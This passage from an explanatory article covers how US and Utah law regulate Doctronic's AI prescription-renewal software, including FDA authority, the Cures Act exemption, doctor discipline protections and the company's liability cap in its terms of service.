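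In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Act does not make such review a general duty. State and federal laws restrict prescribing to licensed professionals, which is why Doctronic needed Utah's waiver. The company regards its software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts told the Associated Press that the FDA has authority over it too. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots.

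Utah's agreement protects a doctor from professional discipline for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep the right to sue the company. This partly achieves the shift in liability that Abulibdeh and colleagues want, but Doctronic's terms of service undermined it by disclaiming the company's liability for malpractice and capping claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The slides for the medical board list updated terms among the pilot's improvements.
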